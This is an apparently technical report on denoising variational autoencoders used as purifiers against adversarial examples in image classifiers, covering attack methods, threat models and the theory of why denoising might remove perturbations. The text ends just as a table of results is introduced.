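# Denoising variational autoencoders as a defence against adversarial examples, and what happens when an attacker differentiates through them

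## What is an adversarial example, and what is a variational autoencoder?

A denoising variational autoencoder is a neural network that takes in a damaged input, usually an image, and returns a reconstruction of the undamaged original. Researchers, including Li and Ji (2018) in *Defense-VAE*, have placed such networks in front of image classifiers as a filter against adversarial examples, which are images that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. Because the filter is also a neural network, an attacker who has a copy of it can calculate how a change to the image will affect the combined output of the filter and classifier. The defence's value depends on how well it withstands attacks that use this calculation.

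### Adversarial examples and budgets

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r that would make the classifier give x + r that label, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They could not solve this exactly, so they approximated a solution with a standard optimiser. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that people can hardly see. In one set of pictures, a leading image classifier of the time labelled every altered photograph "ostrich".

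These networks are far less fragile to random noise than to crafted changes. On images of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

Those digits come from MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of the digits 0 to 9, each in greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels. Fashion-MNIST has the same format and number of images, but shows ten kinds of clothing and accessories. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in colour, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles.

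"Altered slightly" needs a number. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, count x′ as an adversarial example of x if the classifier gets x′ wrong and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Two distances dominate the literature:

- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε.
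- The ℓ2 distance is ordinary Euclidean length: square all the pixel changes, add them up, take the square root. A large change to a few pixels can cost as much as a tiny change to all of them.

Budgets in the two norms can't be compared directly. A common ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by the full 8 steps gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 also used in CIFAR-10 tests. Typical ℓ∞ budgets also vary by dataset. On MNIST they are 0.25 or 0.3, roughly ten times the CIFAR-10 figure, because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the digits after changes of that size.

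Neither norm captures what people see, and real attackers don't have to stay within a limit on either. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of restriction "highly limited" as a model of real threats, but defend it by arguing that a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under looser restrictions too.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a system labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and a stated budget. A defender wants to know the accuracy under the worst changes within the budget, but nobody can usually compute this for a realistic network. An attack only searches for bad changes, so when it fails, a better search may still succeed. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst changes, and a weak attack can make a defence look better than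 it is.

### Three standard attacks

All three attacks below adapt the gradient method used to train networks. Engineers train a network by computing the gradient of a loss L (a measure of how wrong the output is) with respect to the network's weights, then adjusting the weights to reduce L. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image in a way that increases L.

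The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the formula, for a classifier f and correct label y:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Every pixel moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Their explanation of why this crude step works starts with a linear model, which multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and sums the results. If the average size of a weight is m, shifting every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss changes the sum by ε·m·n. This effect grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong.

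Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on this explanation. It reports that a real image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different linear pieces of the network, with more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM still works as an attack, but it is a weak test of a defence, and Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using it as the only one.

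Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where FGSM takes a single large one. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the attacker starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, pulls the result back inside the budget whenever a step has left it. For ℓ∞ that just means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Since the gradient is fresh at each step, the attack can follow a curved loss surface that FGSM would overshoot.

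Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but nearly all had similar final losses. They therefore conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients will do much better than PGD. This assumes that the gradients are informative. Some defences suffer from gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the gradients are useless to an attacker.

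Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the question round. Their attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that succeeds. In its ℓ2 version, for a target class t that the attacker picks, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), with g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The Z values are the classifier's raw class scores, before it converts them into probabilities. With κ at zero, g is positive as long as some other class outscores t, and drops to zero once t has the highest score. The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to succeeding relative to keeping the change small. If c is too small the attack fails, and if it is too large the attack makes a bigger change than it needs to. Carlini and Wagner choose c by binary search, with 20 rounds of up to 10,000 optimisation steps each.

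The attack writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises w, which keeps the pixel between 0 and 1. Raising κ makes the attack continue until the wrong class wins by a larger margin, which requires a larger change to the image but makes the mistake more confident. Because the attack doesn't take a distance budget as input, an evaluator either reports the average distance of the adversarial examples it finds or counts the successes whose distance is below some threshold.

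### Adversarial training and transfer

The best-known defence does without a filter and changes the classifier. In adversarial training, the network trains on adversarial examples that the trainer computes against it as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues gave half the weight in the loss to clean images and half to FGSM versions of them, and kept recomputing those versions against the current state of the network. Mądry and colleagues wrote the general problem as a contest between two optimisations:

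minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights θ. Each training step requires more computation than in ordinary training because it includes a full attack.

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, describe the appeal of a filter. The designer usually trains it separately from the classifier, often without class labels, and expects it to reduce clean accuracy less than adversarial training does.

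Attackers do not always need access to the model they are attacking. An adversarial example made for one model often fools another with a different architecture or different training data. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) and most other work call this transferability. Szegedy and colleagues noticed it from the start, even between networks that had no training images in common.

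How often adversarial examples transfer between models varies widely. In their MNIST experiments, examples built against one linear classifier fooled a near-identical one 87.1% of the time. Between two small networks with hidden layers, the rate was 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other. Larger random noise fooled neither network, so even 6.6% is a real effect. These examples also used the smallest changes the search could find, so they barely crossed the first model's decision boundary and had little margin for fooling a second model. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner recommend testing transfer with high-confidence examples, with κ well above zero.

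An attacker who can only send queries to a system can exploit the same property. The attacker trains a substitute model to imitate the system's outputs, uses the substitute's gradients to create adversarial examples, and then tries them on the original system.

### What the attacker knows

The defended system first passes an image x through a filter, or purifier, P and then through the classifier f, so its output is f(P(x)). A claim that this system is robust means little unless we know which of the two parts the attacker could see.

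| Attacker | Has a copy of | Gradient available |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | neither f nor P | none directly; that of a substitute model at best |
| Classifier-only | f | ∇ₓ L(f(x), y) |
| End-to-end | f and P | ∇ₓ L(f(P(x)), y) |

The classifier-only attacker optimises an image against the classifier alone, then submits it to a system that also has a purifier. *Purify++* (2023) notes that this amounts to a transfer attack, with the bare classifier as the source and the whole system as the target. An end-to-end attacker instead optimises the image to still fool the classifier after purification.

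Papers name these attackers inconsistently, which has consequences. The attacker who knows only the classifier has at least four names. *Purify++* uses "gray-box", as does *MalPurifier* (2023), a paper on detecting Android malware, which also uses "oblivious". *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an attacker who does not know the defence and "adaptive" for one who does. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) uses "black-box" for an attacker who has the classifier's gradients but does not know about the defence, and reserves "gray-box" for one who can run the defence forwards but cannot compute gradients through it. Carlini and colleagues call the classifier-only attacker "zero-knowledge".

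Li and Ji call classifier-only attacks "white-box". *Defense-VAE* uses the term for FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks on the target classifier, to distinguish them from attacks through a substitute. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), "white-box" means that the attacker can obtain anything about both the classifier and the purifier, including their weights. Both usages are defensible, but "white-box" accuracies from the two papers are not directly comparable, because the attack in the first ignores the purifier and the attack in the second targets it. From here on, this report uses "classifier-only" and "end-to-end" as defined in the table, whatever term the original paper uses.

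Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They regard success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a "bare-minimum". A defender may still keep some things secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for every input, provided that the attacker knows their distribution. This exception matters for variational autoencoders because they draw a random sample partway through their computation.

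### From autoencoder to variational autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns an input x into a code z that has far fewer numbers in it, and the decoder turns z back into something the size of x. Training adjusts both networks so that the output resembles the input. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If the code has only 20 numbers, the networks cannot copy every pixel through it, so they have to learn regularities, such as the slant of a digit or the thickness of the stroke, from which the decoder can rebuild most of the picture.

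Plain autoencoders leave the space of codes untidy. Training controls what the decoder does at the codes of the training images and very little in between, so a code from one of the gaps may decode to nonsense. The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, deals with this by making the whole thing probabilistic. It has three ingredients:

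- The prior p(z) is a distribution over codes that the designer fixes in advance, normally a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension.
- The decoder p(x|z) maps a code to a distribution over images. For near-binary images such as MNIST it gives each pixel a probability of being ink.
- The encoder q(z|x) maps an image to a distribution over codes. For each dimension of the code it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.

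To generate an image, the model draws a code z from the prior p(z), then draws an image x from the decoder's distribution p(x|z). Ideally, training would maximise log p(x) for the real images. But p(x) is an integral over every code that might have produced x, with a non-linear network inside it, and is intractable. The true distribution of codes for a given image, p(z|x), is intractable for the same reason, so the encoder approximates it.

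*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) has a short derivation of the way round this. The rules of probability give p(x) = p(x,z) / p(z|x). Multiply and divide by q(z|x), take logarithms, and average over codes from the encoder:

log p(x) = E[ log p(x,z) − log q(z|x) ] + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

E is the average over codes z drawn from q(z|x). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. So the first term on the right never exceeds log p(x), and we can estimate every part of it. This term is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and training a VAE means maximising it. The ELBO falls short of log p(x) by the KL term, which measures the encoder's error in approximating the true distribution of codes. Raising the ELBO therefore improves the model of the images,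 the encoder, or both.

Splitting p(x,z) into p(x|z)·p(z) gives the form that people use in practice:

ELBO = E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The KL term here is a different one, since it compares the encoder's output with the prior and no longer with the unknown p(z|x). The first term rewards reconstruction: encode x, draw a code, decode it, and see how probable the original x is under the result. The second is a penalty on codes that stray from the prior. With Gaussians on both sides it has a closed form, a sum over the dimensions of the code:

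KL = ½ Σ ( μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ² )

A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 matches the prior, so its KL penalty is zero and it holds no information about the image. The penalty is about 0.82 for a dimension with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, and about 6.3 for one with μ = 3 and σ = 0.1, which is a precise code far from the centre.

The reconstruction term alone would shrink σ towards zero and push the codes of different images far apart, leaving more or less a plain autoencoder. If only the penalty applied, every image would have the same code distribution and reconstruction would be hopeless. With both terms, each image gets a small cloud of codes near the centre of the space, and the decoder has to produce a passable version of the image from anywhere in that cloud. Im, Ahn and colleagues (2015), in *Denoising Criterion for Variational Auto-Encoding Framework*, describe a VAE as an autoencoder with noise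 in its hidden layer and a regulariser that keeps the noise from disappearing.

### Getting gradients through a random draw

The random draw between the encoder and decoder makes training difficult because it has no derivative. If one samples z and then treats it as a fixed number, the gradient travels back through the decoder but cannot reach the encoder (*Generative Models*, 2026). A more general estimator that avoids this problem existed in 2013, but Kingma and Welling found its variance too high to be practical.

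Their solution, the reparameterisation trick, is to move the randomness out of the way. Instead of drawing z from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, draw a noise value n from a standard Gaussian, which depends on no weight in either network, and compute

z = μ + σ · n

The distribution of z is the same as before, but z is now an ordinary function of μ and σ, with the randomly drawn n treated as a constant. Suppose μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and n = −0.4, so that z = 0.8. Raising μ by 0.1 raises z by 0.1, and raising σ by 0.1 lowers z by 0.04. The derivatives of z with respect to μ and σ are therefore 1 and −0.4, and the error signal can pass through them into the encoder. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the trick as "a differentiable transformation of parameter-free noise".

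Each training step runs the encoder on a batch of images to get μ and σ for each, draws the noise, forms z, runs the decoder, and computes the ELBO. It then uses the ELBO's gradient to update the weights of both networks. Kingma and Welling found that a single noise draw per image was enough with batches of about 100.

The reparameterisation trick lets gradients flow from the reconstruction back to the input image as well as to the weights, because μ and σ depend on both.

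A plain VAE learns to reconstruct its own input, which is the wrong target for a purifier. As Li and Ji point out, it may reproduce an adversarial image's perturbation along with the rest of the image. A denoising VAE uses the machinery described above but learns to reconstruct a clean image from a corrupted version of it.

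## How is a VAE trained to remove noise, and why might that remove an adversarial perturbation?

A denoising VAE's encoder receives a damaged copy x̃ of an image instead of the clean image x. Im and colleagues worked out how this changes the ELBO.

### The denoising bound

A corruption rule p(x̃|x) produces the damaged copies. It might add Gaussian noise to every pixel, or turn a random 5% of the pixels black or white ("salt-and-pepper" noise). The derivation of the ELBO holds for any distribution over codes, whether or not the encoder saw x itself. Putting q(z|x̃) in place of q(z|x) gives, for one damaged copy,

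log p(x) = E[ log p(x,z) − log q(z|x̃) ] + KL( q(z|x̃) ‖ p(z|x) )

The left side does not depend on x̃. Averaging both sides over all the damaged copies of x therefore gives

log p(x) = L_dvae + E[ KL( q(z|x̃) ‖ p(z|x) ) ]

where L_dvae, the denoising variational bound, is

L_dvae = E[ log p(x|z) ] − E[ KL( q(z|x̃) ‖ p(z) ) ]

The averages are over damaged copies x̃ and codes z drawn from q(z|x̃). The damaged image is used only as the encoder's input, and the reconstruction term measures how well the model reproduces the clean image. With ordinary data augmentation, the model would instead learn to reproduce the damaged image.

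For a fixed decoder, log p(x) is constant, so raising L_dvae lowers the average KL term in the identity. That term is zero when the encoder gives every damaged copy the same codes that a perfect encoder would give the clean image. The codes would then not depend on the damage.

Usually this is impossible, because one damaged image can come from several clean ones. A smudged digit might have been a 4 or a 9. The encoder has to output a single code distribution for both cases, and the one with the lowest average KL is a weighted geometric mean of the two correct distributions. If both are Gaussians of the same width, this mean is also a Gaussian of that width, centred between them, so the code for the smudged digit lies between "4" and "9".

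### Which bound is tighter?

Im and colleagues compare L_dvae with a second bound, called L_marg here, which is the ELBO for an encoder that averages its code distributions over all damaged copies of an image. The averaged distribution is q̃(z|x) = E[ q(z|x̃) ], where x̃ is a damaged copy of the image x. If each q(z|x̃) is a Gaussian, q̃(z|x) is a mixture of Gaussians and can have several peaks, which a plain VAE's single Gaussian cannot. L_marg contains the logarithm of an average over every possible damaged copy, which can't be computed in practice, so L_dvae is used as a tractable substitute.

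Im and colleagues rank the two as log p(x) ≥ L_dvae ≥ L_marg. The second inequality is the wrong way round, as their own identity shows. The shortfall of each bound is

log p(x) − L_marg = KL( E[ q(z|x̃) ] ‖ p(z|x) )

log p(x) − L_dvae = E[ KL( q(z|x̃) ‖ p(z|x) ) ]

KL is convex, so the KL of an average is never more than the average of the KLs. The first shortfall is therefore no larger than the second, and L_marg ≥ L_dvae. *Semi-Implicit Variational Inference* (Yin and Zhou, 2018) proves this inequality for pooled encoders in general.

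A toy case shows how L_marg and L_dvae differ. Suppose there are only two codes, A and B, and the true distribution over codes given x assigns each a probability of one half. There are two equally likely damaged copies of x, and the encoder always maps the first to A and the second to B. Pooling the encoder's distributions for the two copies gives the true distribution, so L_marg equals log p(x). The distribution for each copy alone has a KL divergence of log 2 from the true one, so L_dvae is lower by log 2, or about 0.69.

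The mistake is in an appendix proof, which takes a lemma that holds when the code is independent of the damaged copy and applies it to a code drawn from that copy's distribution, q(z|x̃). Such a code is on average more probable under q(z|x̃) than under the pool, which reverses the inequality.

L_dvae is still a valid lower bound, and the training method built on it is sound, but the paper's claim that extra layers of noise tighten the bound is wrong. L_dvae equals L_marg minus E[ KL( q(z|x̃) ‖ q̃(z|x) ) ], which measures how much the code depends on which damaged copy the encoder received. Having L_dvae below L_marg is better for a purifier than the order the paper claims, because maximising L_dvae then penalises any code that varies with the damage.

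### The training loop

Each step of training changes the plain VAE's loop in two places, the input and the target:

1. Take a batch of clean images x and draw a damaged copy x̃ of each one from p(x̃|x).
2. Pass x̃ through the encoder, the random draw and the decoder, as in a plain VAE.
3. Compute the loss, which is the reconstruction's error against the clean x plus the KL penalty.
4. Update the weights of both networks.

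When the model later works as a purifier, the incoming image takes the place of x̃.

Using several damaged copies of each image makes the estimate of L_dvae less noisy, but the gain is small. Im and colleagues tried 1, 5 and 10 copies on MNIST, and the negative bound (lower is better) settled at 94.97, 94.44 and 94.39. They consider one copy reasonable in practice.

The amount of noise matters more than its type. With a one-layer encoder and one code per image, the negative bound was 96.14 without noise, 95.52 with 5% salt-and-pepper noise, 96.12 with 10% and 96.83 with 15%. Too much noise destroys information the decoder needs and makes the training inputs unlike the test images. These experiments measured how well the model fits its data and did not involve adversarial examples.

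### Random noise or stored attacks?

Li and Ji use adversarial perturbations as the corruption. They first train a classifier in the usual way, then attack it with three methods at four settings each. The methods are FGSM, a variant called RAND-FGSM that takes a small random step first, and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The two FGSM attacks use ε = 0.25, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4, and the Carlini-Wagner attack uses four learning rates. Every clean image thus gets twelve adversarial versions, which on MNIST makes 720,000 training pairs. Writing x̂ = x + δ for the adversarial image, the loss of Defense-VAE is

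− E[ log p(x|z) ] + KL( q(z|x̂) ‖ p(z) ), with z drawn from q(z|x̂)

This is L_dvae with the sign flipped. The identity above still applies, and the corruption rule here picks one of the twelve stored images at random.

The network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST has an encoder of four convolutional layers, followed by two parallel layers that output the means and spreads for a code of 128 numbers. The decoder roughly mirrors the encoder. For CIFAR-10 and a dataset of faces, Li and Ji made the networks one or two layers deeper. About five passes through the training pairs were usually enough.

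Li and Ji also describe two optional steps. One retrains the classifier on the purifier's reconstructions so that it adapts to their slight blur. The other trains the purifier and classifier jointly by adding the classifier's usual cross-entropy loss to the loss above. They call the second option "end-to-end", but the term refers to the training and doesn't mean that they attacked the system end to end.

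A purifier learns different things from Gaussian noise than from stored attacks. Generating Gaussian noise doesn't require a classifier, so one purifier can be used with any number of classifiers. Each draw is new, and over time the draws cover every direction around an image, though they rarely move it far in any one direction. Stored attacks move the image far, but only in the few directions that fool one particular classifier. FGSM also uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation carries some information about that label. A purifier could in principle learn to use this information, which an attacker's perturbation need not contain.

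Li and Ji compute their attacks against the classifier alone, before training the purifier, whereas adversarial training computes new attacks throughout training. The purifier's training pairs therefore include no perturbations designed to survive purification.

The purifier generalised to perturbations like the ones it had trained on, and much less well to others. In the paper's own test, it was trained on two of the attacks and tested on the third. Leaving out either FGSM variant made little difference. Leaving out Carlini-Wagner cut the accuracy under that attack by about half or more on all four classifiers, in one case from 87% to 43%. Adding training examples from DeepFool, an attack with a similar pattern, restored most of the lost accuracy.

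### A purifier that trains only on clean images

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019) trained the VAE in *PuVAE* only on undamaged images. It is class-conditional, meaning that the encoder receives a class label along with the image, and the decoder receives the label along with the code. During training, this is the correct label.

The loss adds a third term to the standard reconstruction error and KL penalty. A separate classifier with fixed weights labels the reconstruction, and the third term is its cross-entropy against the correct label. This term rewards reconstructions that a classifier can recognise. The coefficients are 0.01 for reconstruction, 0.1 for the KL penalty and 10 for the classifier term. The code has 32 numbers, a quarter as many as in Defense-VAE. Hwang and colleagues wanted to avoid the information loss of ordinary pooling, so the encoder uses dilated convolutions, whose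 filters skip over pixels to cover a wider area.

The correct label is unknown at test time, so PuVAE produces one reconstruction for each possible label, or ten for a ten-class problem. It then gives the target classifier the reconstruction with the smallest root-mean-square distance from the input. The noise in the code has a tenth of the standard deviation used in training, a value that Hwang and colleagues chose by search.

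The reasoning is that the VAE has learned only what clean members of each class look like, so it can only turn an adversarial image into one of those. The chosen coefficients encourage this by making the KL penalty outweigh the reconstruction term. The decoder then produces a typical member of the class it is given, even if the input belongs to a different one. This setting gave the highest accuracy.

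There are two difficulties with the argument. Nothing in the loss says where the encoder should send an image unlike its training data, so the removal of the perturbation is a hope about how the network extrapolates. And the distance comparison is itself a classifier. If an attacker can bring the input nearer to the reconstruction for a wrong label, PuVAE will give the target classifier a clean, typical picture of the wrong class. (The hard switch between ten candidates also affects the attacker's gradients.)

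### Why might denoising remove a perturbation?

*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) divides purifiers into those that move an image towards regions where data are denser and those that project it onto a manifold, a low-dimensional curved surface near which the clean data lie. VAE purifiers can use both ideas, and can also rely on the code having few dimensions.

The density argument starts from squared error. If a decoder's distribution is a Gaussian of fixed width, its reconstruction term is the squared error between output and clean image, up to constants. For a given damaged image x̃, many clean images are possible, and the single guess with the smallest average squared error is their mean, E[x|x̃]. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, Tweedie's formula gives this mean exactly:

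E[x|x̃] = x̃ + σ² ∇ log p_σ(x̃)

Here p_σ is the density of noisy images, which is the density of clean images blurred by the noise. The gradient of its logarithm points in the direction where the density rises fastest, so the best denoiser moves each image towards places where data are more common. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved a small-noise version of this for denoising autoencoders, with the density of the clean data in place of p_σ. The autoencoder learns the direction from examples, without needing a formula for the density.

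If a pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability and noise with σ = 0.2 is added, the best guess of its original value from the noisy value x̃ is 1 / (1 + exp(−(x̃ − 0.5)/0.04)). This maps 0.7 to 0.993 and 0.3 to 0.007, so the denoiser removes nearly all of a 0.3 displacement.

If an adversarial perturbation moves an image into a region where data are rare, moving the image towards higher density should reverse some of the perturbation's effect. *NADD* (2026), a paper on purification with diffusion models, states that regions of higher density are less likely to contain adversarial examples. Hoang and colleagues add that a density peak is a stable target, because slightly different inputs near it all end up in the same place.

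But the density contains no class labels, so moving uphill restores the right class only if the nearest dense region belongs to that class. Hoang and colleagues also warn that a purifier that simply follows the gradient can stop wherever the gradient is zero, including at saddle points and places where the learned gradient is wrong.

The argument also fits a denoising VAE only loosely. Alain and Bengio's result is for a denoiser with unlimited capacity trained only on squared error, whereas a VAE has a KL penalty, random sampling and a narrow code. Tweedie's formula does not apply when the VAE is trained on stored attacks, as in Defense-VAE. The squared-error optimum is then still a posterior mean, but over the clean images that one of the twelve attacks could have turned into x̂.

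A simpler argument is that the code is too small to keep most of the detail in an input. Defense-VAE's code has 128 numbers and PuVAE's has 32, while an MNIST image has 784 pixels. As a rough guide, if the purifier were a linear projection onto a subspace with as many dimensions as the code, a perturbation in a random direction would keep on average 16% of its squared length with 128 dimensions and 4% with 32.

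However, an attacker can search for changes that the projection keeps instead of choosing a random direction. A code with enough capacity to represent the right class can also represent a wrong one. One code dimension with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 has a KL penalty of about 2.3, roughly the information needed to identify one class out of ten. Making the code narrower mostly reduces accuracy on clean images, especially detailed ones. Hoang and colleagues say that an earlier purifier based on autoencoders does not work well on complex data such as CIFAR-10.

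The manifold argument treats plausible digits as points on a surface. Moving along the surface changes features such as a digit's slant or thickness, while moving off it produces an image that is no longer a plausible digit. *PuVAE* and other work assume that adversarial perturbations point mostly off the surface. According to the 2012 review *Representation Learning*, the reconstruction should map an input towards the nearest point on the surface, which would remove the off-surface part of the perturbation.

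Alain and Bengio explain why training produces this behaviour. The loss on damaged images makes the autoencoder as insensitive to its input as possible, but to reconstruct neighbouring clean images, it must still produce a different output for each. It therefore stays sensitive to changes along the surface and becomes insensitive to changes across it.

By the same explanation, a purifier has to preserve changes along the surface, because clean images differ from one another in these directions. If a small change along the surface crosses the classifier's decision boundary, the purifier will not remove it. The protection therefore depends on whether such changes exist within the attacker's budget, and on how little a trained network's output changes when its input moves off the surface.

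### Average error and worst-case error

All three arguments describe how a denoiser treats typical noise, and an adversarial perturbation is not typical. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, put the two cases side by side. For a denoiser P and a noisy image x + n, the average error is

E[ ‖P(x + n) − x‖² ]

and the worst-case error under an ℓ2 budget ε is

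E[ maximum over ‖e‖₂ ≤ ε of ‖P(x + n + e) − x‖² ]

Training on noise lowers the first. An attacker cares about the second.

On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 typically has an ℓ2 norm of about 5.5 (0.1 × √3072), while an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.74. A denoiser that can remove noise more than three times as large might seem able to remove the perturbation easily.

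The training noise is spread over 3,072 directions, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 along any one direction fixed in advance. The adversarial perturbation has its full length of 1.74 along a single direction, which is about 17 standard deviations. The chance that a random draw goes that far in that direction is less than one in 10⁶⁷, so no training run will include such an input.

More noise narrows the gap only slowly. For 1.74 to be a three-sigma event, σ would have to be about 0.58 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which would obscure most of the image. For an image with n values, the ratio of the perturbation's length to σ is ε√n/σ. If σ equals the ℓ∞ budget ε, the ratio is 28 on MNIST and 55 on CIFAR-10.

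The loss function has the same blind spot. Alain and Bengio show that for small Gaussian noise the denoising loss is approximately

‖r(x) − x‖² + σ² · (sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian)

averaged over the data, where r is the autoencoder. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each output value changes when each input value changes slightly. The penalty adds up the squared responses over all directions and sets no limit on any single one. Compare two imaginary CIFAR-10 denoisers, with σ = 0.1. One passes on a tenth of any change in every direction, which gives a penalty of 0.31. The other blocks all changes except those in one direction, which it magnifies five times, for a penalty of 0.25. The second has the lower loss. Yet a perturbation of length 1.74 can move its output by 8.7, against 0.17 for the first.

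Even an ideal denoiser is steep in places. Manor and Michaeli (2023) state in *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising* that the Jacobian of the ideal denoiser for Gaussian noise equals the covariance of the possible clean images given x̃, divided by σ². The denoiser is therefore nearly flat where only one clean image is plausible, because the covariance is close to zero, and steep where two very different images are plausible. For the black-or-white pixel, the slope is about 0.001 near a noisy value of 0.9 but 6.25 at 0.5, and moving the input from 0.46 to 0.54 moves the output from 0.27 to 0.73.

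This hurts an ideal denoiser only if the attacker can reach an input where its output changes steeply. If the only two candidates are equally likely clean images a distance D apart, the steepest point is halfway between them. An attacker who can move an image by at most 1.74 in ℓ2 distance can reach that point from either clean image only if D is below about 3.5. If the images are further apart, the ideal denoiser would return something close to the right one, which is the best case for purification. But a trained network approximates the ideal denoiser only where it had training data, and the 17-sigma calculation implies that the attacker's inputs are far outside that region.

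Measurements on modern image generators also suggest that a denoiser's average error is a poor guide to its steepness. Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, compared three pre-trained denoisers of increasing quality as generators, using 100 photographs at each noise level. The denoisers' average errors were almost indistinguishable, but the better generators had clearly larger top Jacobian eigenvalues, which measure the strongest amplification of small input changes. Training a denoiser to respond more strongly in the main directions improved the generated images, as did training it to respond less to irrelevant noise. Graikos and colleagues did not attack these models, but their results are a reason not to assume that a better generative model makes a steadier purifier.

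Krainovic and colleagues give the best evidence on the other side. They prove that, for signals in a flat subspace, training a linear denoiser with extra Gaussian noise at a suitable level minimises its worst-case ℓ2 error. This denoiser projects the input onto the subspace and then shrinks it towards zero. For example, with a signal energy of 1, random noise of energy 0.16 within the subspace and an attack budget of 0.5, their formula lowers the factor multiplying the projected input from 0.86 to 0.68. This reduces the worst-case error but raises the average squared error from 0.138 to 0.176. In experiments with a neural network that denoises photographs, noise training did about as well as adversarial training on worst-case error.

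So noise training can improve stability, provided the designer chooses the noise level to suit the attack budget. The linear proof does not carry over directly to a VAE purifier. In the flat model, all directions within the subspace are alike, so an attacker has no single weak direction to find. The worst perturbation for the optimal denoiser lies entirely inside the subspace, where projection removes none of it and only the shrinkage helps. Krainovic and colleagues mention other work in which a deblurring network stayed sensitive to ℓ∞ perturbations despite noise training.

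Their results also concern squared error, and they point out that reconstruction has no counterpart to a classifier's decision boundary. A purifier can return an image very close to the original but leave enough of the perturbation to change the label, or it can make a large error in the background that the classifier ignores. The defence depends on how f(P(x)) responds to the worst change within the budget, which neither the purifier's denoising error nor its steepness measures on its own.

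## How well do VAE purifiers do when the attack ignores them?

Against attacks that ignore the purifier, VAE purifiers restore nearly all of a classifier's accuracy on handwritten digits, most of it on pictures of clothing, and about half of it on small colour photographs. Most attacks in these experiments use gradients from the classifier alone, some use gradients from a substitute model, and one uses no gradients. As far as the papers describe their methods, none of the attacks takes gradients through the purifier.

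### Digits and clothing

Li and Ji tested Defense-VAE with four classifiers, copying the experiments behind Defense-GAN, a purifier that Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa published in 2018. They used the gradient of the classifier alone to compute an adversarial version of each test image, then passed the result through the VAE and on to the classifier. The attacks were FGSM and RAND-FGSM with ε = 0.3, and the ℓ2 version of Carlini-Wagner. They had trained the VAE on all three attacks, and 0.3 was one of the values of ε used in training.

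The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over all attacks and classifiers. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of faces, which the classifiers sort into male and female.

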